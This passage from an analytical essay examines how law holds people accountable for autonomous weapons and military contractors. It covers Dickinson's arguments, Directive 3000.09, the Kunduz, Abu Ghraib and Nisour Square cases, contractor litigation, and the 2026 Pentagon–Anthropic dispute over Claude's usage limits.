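Dickinson claims that the whole is "very likely" worse than the sum of its parts. In the Harpy example, however, the problems caused by autonomy and contracting mostly add up across different cases and rarely compound each other in a single case. Autonomy is the obstacle when no person had a guilty mind, while a contractor's independence is the obstacle when the contractor did have one and the prosecutor wants to convict the official above. If the analyst made an honest mistake, the official's control over the analyst doesn't matter, because the analyst committed no crime that could be attributed to the official.

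They could still combine when knowledge is divided between people. Suppose only the analyst knew that families had moved in beside the radar, and only the officer knew that a Harpy would search the area. Nobody then knew enough to be reckless. Such a split is more likely when the analyst works for a company and the officer serves in a military unit. This is probably the best case for Dickinson's claim. She comes close to making it when she describes contractors feeding information into an autonomous system, but she says only that the problem then "magnifies exponentially" and gives no example.

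Dickinson's argument is also a prediction about what courts will do, and she cites no prosecution that failed for this reason. According to Bo, as of 2025 there had been no war-crimes prosecutions over autonomous weapons or targeting with artificial intelligence.

In a 2023 article to which Bo was replying, Kevin Jon Heller objects that the gap isn't new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that the gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

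Bo agrees that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and people increasingly make targeting decisions with machines. One of her examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. A source told the magazine +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing. Bo expects prosecutors to focus more on failures to supervise such systems and on whether the risks were foreseeable.

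Heller's objection works against the Harpy example as Dickinson presents it, because a pilot who bombed the same radar after an honest misjudgement would also go free. Bo's reply supports Dickinson's broader point about fragmentation. But Bo also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how targeting staff and commanders can each blame someone else for a mistaken strike. This can happen without an autonomous weapon, so autonomy probably makes an existing problem worse.

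### The weapons in use now, and Directive 3000.09

Dickinson chose a partially autonomous weapon because, she wrote in 2018, no fully autonomous weapon was in operation. Drake notes that Scharre called the Harpy "fully autonomous" that same year. The definition is still in dispute, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Yet autonomous weapons are now in operation under both the Pentagon's 2012 definition and the Red Cross's 2026 definition. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area and attack when they detect a target that meets preset conditions. Mako writes that armed forces have already used most of these technologies in war. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal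 memo recently set deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Dickinson also writes that the United States issued a "temporary ban" on fully autonomous systems in 2012, citing Defense Department Directive 3000.09. This is misleading, because the directive instead requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. When the department updated the directive in January 2023, it said the core had not changed, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). An official told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Under both versions, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent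 military need. Breaking Defense also discussed a statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, though later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

The 2023 version also requires hardware and software testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training that teaches operators and commanders the system's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These rules could matter in a criminal case because commanders who have learned how a weapon fails cannot easily claim they were unaware of the risk.

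The directive may already have changed, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One stated aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing. A bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would put review and verification requirements into law.

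### Administrative accountability

Dickinson would supplement criminal law with what she calls administrative accountability, meaning investigation and non-criminal discipline inside government. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* she argues that scholars have neglected it. It doesn't depend on proving criminal intent, and it can change an organization as well as punish a person. She finds some legal basis for it in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to suppress all breaches, including those that aren't war crimes.

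US policy at the time required the military to report and investigate any credible allegation that someone had violated the law of war. A commander usually begins with an informal inquiry. In the Army, an officer who was not involved in the incident may then gather evidence and recommend action under Regulation 15-6. Penalties range from counselling and reprimands to loss of pay, reduction in rank and removal from the service. If credible evidence of a war crime emerges, the case goes to prosecutors.

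Canada, Australia and Britain have similar procedures, which mainly establish facts. A Canadian board of inquiry has at least two officers and can call witnesses. Australia starts with a "Quick Assessment" and can escalate to a commission of inquiry, which can compel some civilians to testify and generally sits in public. British ministers can set up inquiries inside or outside the military.

Her main example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, which killed 42 people. The crew of an AC-130 gunship had taken off early, without the list of protected sites. Their video link failed, and enemy fire disrupted the targeting system. Ground forces who could not see the building confirmed it as the target. Senior officials had both the list and the hospital's coordinates but did not notice that they matched. Investigators found violations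 of the law of war but no war crimes. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, and the defense secretary ordered a review of training, rules of engagement and command systems.

The Kunduz strike also bears on Dickinson's larger theory. By her account it involved no autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and she mentions no contractor, yet responsibility was spread so widely that nobody faced criminal charges. Drake classes the AC-130 used in the strike as semi-autonomous, but most of the errors Dickinson lists were made by people who failed to check or share information.

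Her Patriot example is less reliable. She says a general investigated the accidents and found no one negligent or reckless, but also that he faulted a fighter pilot for rushing a decision "to bomb". That cannot describe a ground-based missile battery, so she may have confused two incidents. Drake repeats the finding, citing Dickinson. A separate Defense Science Board study of the Patriot is better evidence that such inquiries can be useful, since it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

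Dickinson acknowledges that the officials in charge have wide discretion, may not be independent, and often work in secret. She cites the military law expert Eugene Fidell, who criticized the Kunduz investigation for being closed and would have preferred a partly public court of inquiry. Fidell also wanted someone other than commanders to decide whether to prosecute. Dickinson proposes a Defense Department directive that would set out which accidents with autonomous weapons count as possible violations, and which penalties and procedures apply.

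Drake objects that an organization investigating itself is open to bias, and that the results focus on future reforms without properly holding individuals accountable for past harm. The objection about bias is strong, and more openness would only partly address it. The objection about accountability goes too far, since the sixteen people in the Kunduz case were penalized for what they had already done, though human rights groups considered those penalties too light. Another weakness is that most of the penalties Dickinson lists are for people in uniform. A company's analyst has no military rank to lose, and Dickinson does not explain how this system would discipline the contractor who supplied the intelligence.

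## Abu Ghraib and Nisour Square: contract terms and oversight as remedies

Dickinson looks beyond military discipline to government contracts as a way to regulate contractors. Since 2006 she has argued that companies doing the government's work should be subject to "public-law values", the standards people expect of government itself, such as respect for human dignity, transparency and accountability. An agency can write those standards into a contract and drop a company that ignores them. She developed the idea mainly in her 2011 book and later articles, drawing much of her evidence from two scandals in Iraq.

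### Two scandals in Iraq

After the 2003 invasion, the US government hired CACI, a Virginia company, to provide interrogation services at Abu Ghraib prison. In April 2004 news outlets released photographs of naked, hooded prisoners posed in human pyramids and held on leashes. Military investigators concluded that CACI employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners, according to a press release from the former prisoners' lawyers that Isenberg reposted in *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026). The military court-martialled soldiers who had worked under the contractors. Dickinson writes that military justice did not cover the contractors themselves in the early years of the war, so the military could not court-martial them. In *Book Discussion “Outsourcing War and Peace”* (2012), part of a symposium on her book at the law blog Opinio Juris, she noted that military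 reports had also criticized the poor vetting and training of contract interrogators and translators.

In 2007, guards from Blackwater, which the State Department had hired to protect diplomats, fired into a crowd in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 people. A State Department report later found that the embassy had given guards full guidance on when they could use deadly force but less explicit guidance on how. It also found that the State and Defense departments had different rules for their contractors.

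Both cases suggest that the contracts were too vague, but better terms might not have been enough at Abu Ghraib. Soldiers took part in the same abuse, although they had military training and faced courts martial.

### What the contracts should require

Dickinson draws part of her model from domestic contracting. Government agencies in the United States had already hired companies to run prisons, health care and welfare-to-work programmes, and had some experience of writing public standards into the contracts and monitoring compliance. She found that contracts for work abroad fell short of these domestic ones. Agencies had drafted many of the Iraq and Afghanistan contracts quickly and outside normal procedures, with little detail about the services they were buying.

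Dickinson wants contracts to set clear rules on force and to require training in the rules of human rights and humanitarian law that are relevant to the job. She would also require companies to check recruits for past abuses. The accreditation schemes she supports add a duty to report and investigate abuses and to punish the people responsible.

The government adopted much of these remedies for security companies. Dickinson writes that their contracts now restrict the use of force, forbid human trafficking, and require companies to check employees for criminal records and human rights abuses. Employees who may use force must learn the same rules on force that would apply to soldiers.

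For interrogation, the job at the centre of the Abu Ghraib scandal, the main remedy was instead to stop outsourcing the work. In 2009, Congress barred contractors from interrogating the Defense Department's detainees unless the defense secretary decides that national security requires a waiver. The CIA issued a similar policy.

### Who checks

Contracting officers are formally responsible for overseeing contracts. In Iraq and Afghanistan they were scarce, and few had experience with services such as armed security. These officers depend on representatives who watch the work on the ground, and in 2012 Dickinson called the shortage of trained people for this role a "perennial problem". Agencies have since appointed more monitors, offered them incentives to serve in conflict zones, and required training and experience in overseeing security contracts.

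Accreditation gives part of the checking to outsiders. From her domestic comparison, Dickinson concluded that it works better when civil society and government take part, as in American health care, than when industry dominates, as with private prisons. Two schemes now cover security companies:

| | PSC.1 | International Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | US officials and industry representatives | Companies, governments and civil society groups |
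| What it covers | Training, vetting, reporting and investigating abuses, sanctions | Humanitarian law and human rights law, including limits on force and bans on torture and forced labour |
| Who must follow it | Security companies that want US government contracts | Companies that join |

The 2010 Code fills a legal gap, since human rights law does not clearly bind private companies. An association of 160 companies, 59 civil society organizations and eight states certifies and monitors members. In 2012 Dickinson wanted the United States to make membership a condition of winning a contract, but the condition she describes in 2026 is accreditation under PSC.1. By her reasoning, the Code should be the more reliable scheme, because civil society groups help to run it.

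Dickinson has good evidence that the rules changed but much less that contractors behave differently, so it is hard to tell how well these remedies work. In March 2012 the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction testified that 90 percent of roughly 24,000 security contractors there lacked proper vetting. The government also did not systematically track how many civilians they had killed. Some of the reforms came later, but Dickinson gives no newer figures for comparison, and in 2026 she still calls oversight "spotty".

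Military lawyers who advise commanders are a further check on soldiers. For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), Dickinson interviewed uniformed lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She argued that these lawyers are most effective at keeping troops within the law when they work alongside the troops, believe in the rules, have a separate chain of command and can help get offenders punished. These interviews are better evidence of how lawyers see their influence than of how often commanders follow their advice. The study is also relevant to contractors, because commanders often reported that they had no way of knowing when private guards were entering an area and no clear means of directing them. A contract monitor may also be on site, but usually has to act through the company.

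### Would the government enforce its own terms?

At the Opinio Juris symposium, Chris Borgen suggested that the executive branch may not want better oversight of contractors, since outsourcing increases its power. This is a serious problem for a remedy that the executive branch has to enforce. Dickinson replied that extra freedom of action may be one motive for outsourcing, and that Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama had all used contractors to make war politically easier. But she thought the main driver was the belief that companies do the work more cheaply and efficiently. She wrote that outsourcing would be very hard to reverse, and that this was a reason to keep looking for ways to protect public values within it.

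In her reply, she explains why governments hire contractors, but not why an administration that benefits from weak oversight would enforce strict terms. When another participant, Jeffrey Walker, noted that agencies rarely terminate a contract for default, she agreed that they would have to use termination and bans on future contracts more often. Enforcement by someone outside the contracting agency would partly answer Borgen's objection, so the record in the courts is important.

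### Prosecutions and pardons

Congress expanded two ways to prosecute contractors. In 2007 it gave military courts more power to try contractors in conflict zones, though the military has rarely used that power. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets federal courts try Defense Department contractors for certain crimes committed abroad, and Congress extended it to other agencies' contractors if the agency was supporting a Defense Department mission.

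Federal prosecutors used that act against the Nisour Square guards, who worked for a State Department contractor. They convicted four guards, one of murder and three of manslaughter and firearms charges. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. The convictions show that prosecutors can win such cases, but the pardons support Borgen's objection, because the president can cancel even the heaviest penalty.

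### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Victims can also sue. In a lawsuit filed in 2008, a Virginia jury found CACI liable in 2024 for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded three Iraqis $14 million each. Of each award, $11 million was punitive, according to Just Security. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) describes the case as the only one by victims of American torture after the September 11 attacks to reach trial.

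An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, then reversed itself within six months. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US federal courts. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international norms. The ruling left, at most, claims for three offences recognized in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

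According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the Iraqis' lawyers argued that their claims corresponded to piracy because CACI had pursued profit and committed acts of cruelty without a government's authority, in a place beyond any foreign government's control. The judges disagreed and on 28 August ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). On 30 November the three Iraqis asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

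Dickinson's 2026 article cites the $42 million award as a sign that victims have a better chance against contractors than against the government. The award no longer supports that claim unless the Supreme Court intervenes.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

A different ruling the same year supports her argument more strongly. The case arose from a 2016 attack on a US base in Afghanistan, in which a suicide bomber who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, wounded an American soldier, Winston Tyler Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, alleging that it had supervised the man negligently. The lower courts blocked the suit because the military had command authority over the supervision of local workers on the base.

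On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court revived Hencely's lawsuit by six votes to three, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026). The majority held that a contractor is protected only when its conduct can count as the government's own, which excludes a company that breaks its contract or disobeys military instructions. The three dissenters argued that such lawsuits would draw courts into judging military decisions in a combat zone and might expose sensitive information. The case has gone back to the lower courts, so Hencely has not yet won damages.

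Under the decision, precise contract terms can help victims even if the government is unwilling to enforce them. If a contract says exactly how a company must train or supervise its staff, an injured person can use a breach of that term to counter the company's claim to protection. A breach is much harder to show when the contract is vague. But a company that carries out a bad instruction may still be protected, because the instruction came from the government.

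### An analyst watching drone video

Few of these reforms would apply to the analyst in the Harpy example, who reported from drone video that nobody lived near the radar. PSC.1 is a standard for security companies, and the rules on force cover employees who may use it. Dickinson concedes that the reforms concentrated on force, trafficking, fraud and waste, while contractors in intelligence and cyber operations "received less discussion". The 2007 law on military courts covers contractors in conflict zones, so it probably would not apply to someone at a base in Florida, where the analysts in the Oruzgan convoy case worked.

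An agency could still put her terms into the analyst's contract. Training could cover how to tell civilians from fighters on a screen and what commanders need to know to judge proportionality. The analyst would have to report a suspected unlawful strike and cooperate with the investigation. If the analyst lied or ignored procedures, the agency could demand a replacement or end the company's contract. These penalties would partly fill the gap that administrative accountability leaves for civilians.

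The main gap in these remedies is that they do not cover honest mistakes. An analyst who follows every procedure but misreads a blurred picture has not broken the contract. A monitor can check whether the company supplied trained people, but only someone else who studied the same video could say whether the analyst read it correctly. *Hencely* might not help the victims' families either, because if the analyst did exactly what the military instructed, a court could treat the analysis as the military's own conduct. The officer who relied on the report may also have acted reasonably. Contract terms would deal with a dishonest or untrained analyst, but would do little about the fragmentation that worries Dickinson most. Requiring analysts to record what they reported, and how sure they were, would at least help investigators reconstruct the decision.

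### The second phase, from 2025

These remedies depend on the government writing contracts carefully and monitoring the work done under them. In her 2026 article, Dickinson argues that this became harder to rely on in 2025, when what she calls a second phase of privatization began. In the first phase, from 1989 to 2024, the government moved work to contractors. In the second, the Trump administration has cancelled contracts and grants in bulk, using artificial intelligence to help choose which to cancel, and she expects it to award new ones quickly.

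The US Agency for International Development lost about 90 percent of its awards, worth more than $60 billion. The Defense Department cut about $10 billion. Government contracts usually let an agency cancel them for its own "convenience" if it pays a fee. A company that objects may have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot order the government to reverse the cancellation.

In 2012 Walker complained that agencies hardly ever ended a contract over poor performance. They later ended contracts on a huge scale, but mostly for reasons unrelated to abuse. Termination works as a penalty only if companies believe good conduct will protect them, and mass cancellations weaken that belief.

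Dickinson has weaker evidence for the next step, the rapid award of new contracts. She warns that these contracts may go to donors and loyalists without the usual checks, but in 2026 this was still largely a prediction. One of her examples is a plan associated with Erik Prince, Blackwater's former chief executive, for contractors to take over US operations against the Houthis in Yemen.

The officials who might catch abuses have also become less secure in their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed at least twelve inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies. A special inspector general had reported the vetting failures in Afghanistan. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The removals weaken the separate chain of command that Dickinson considered important in her 2010 study, although military lawyers still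 advise commanders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, tried to use a contract to limit the military. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

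In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, drawing on the later court opinion). The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

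Under Dickinson's programme, the government sets standards for the company it buys from. In this case the company set limits on the government, which raises a different question about democratic control. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is strong because voters can replace a president but have no say over a company's management.

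But "any lawful use" restrains the military only as much as the law does, and the law leaves much open. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. Government lawyers also play a large part in deciding what is lawful. For example, they concluded that the strikes on Libya and the drug boats were not "hostilities".

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and the wider ban. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

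On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News also reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

Even the ruling that favoured Anthropic therefore gives a supplier's limits little protection. The company can refuse to sell without them, but the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that asks for none. These limits would be more durable if every major supplier insisted on them or if Congress put them into law.

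On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.
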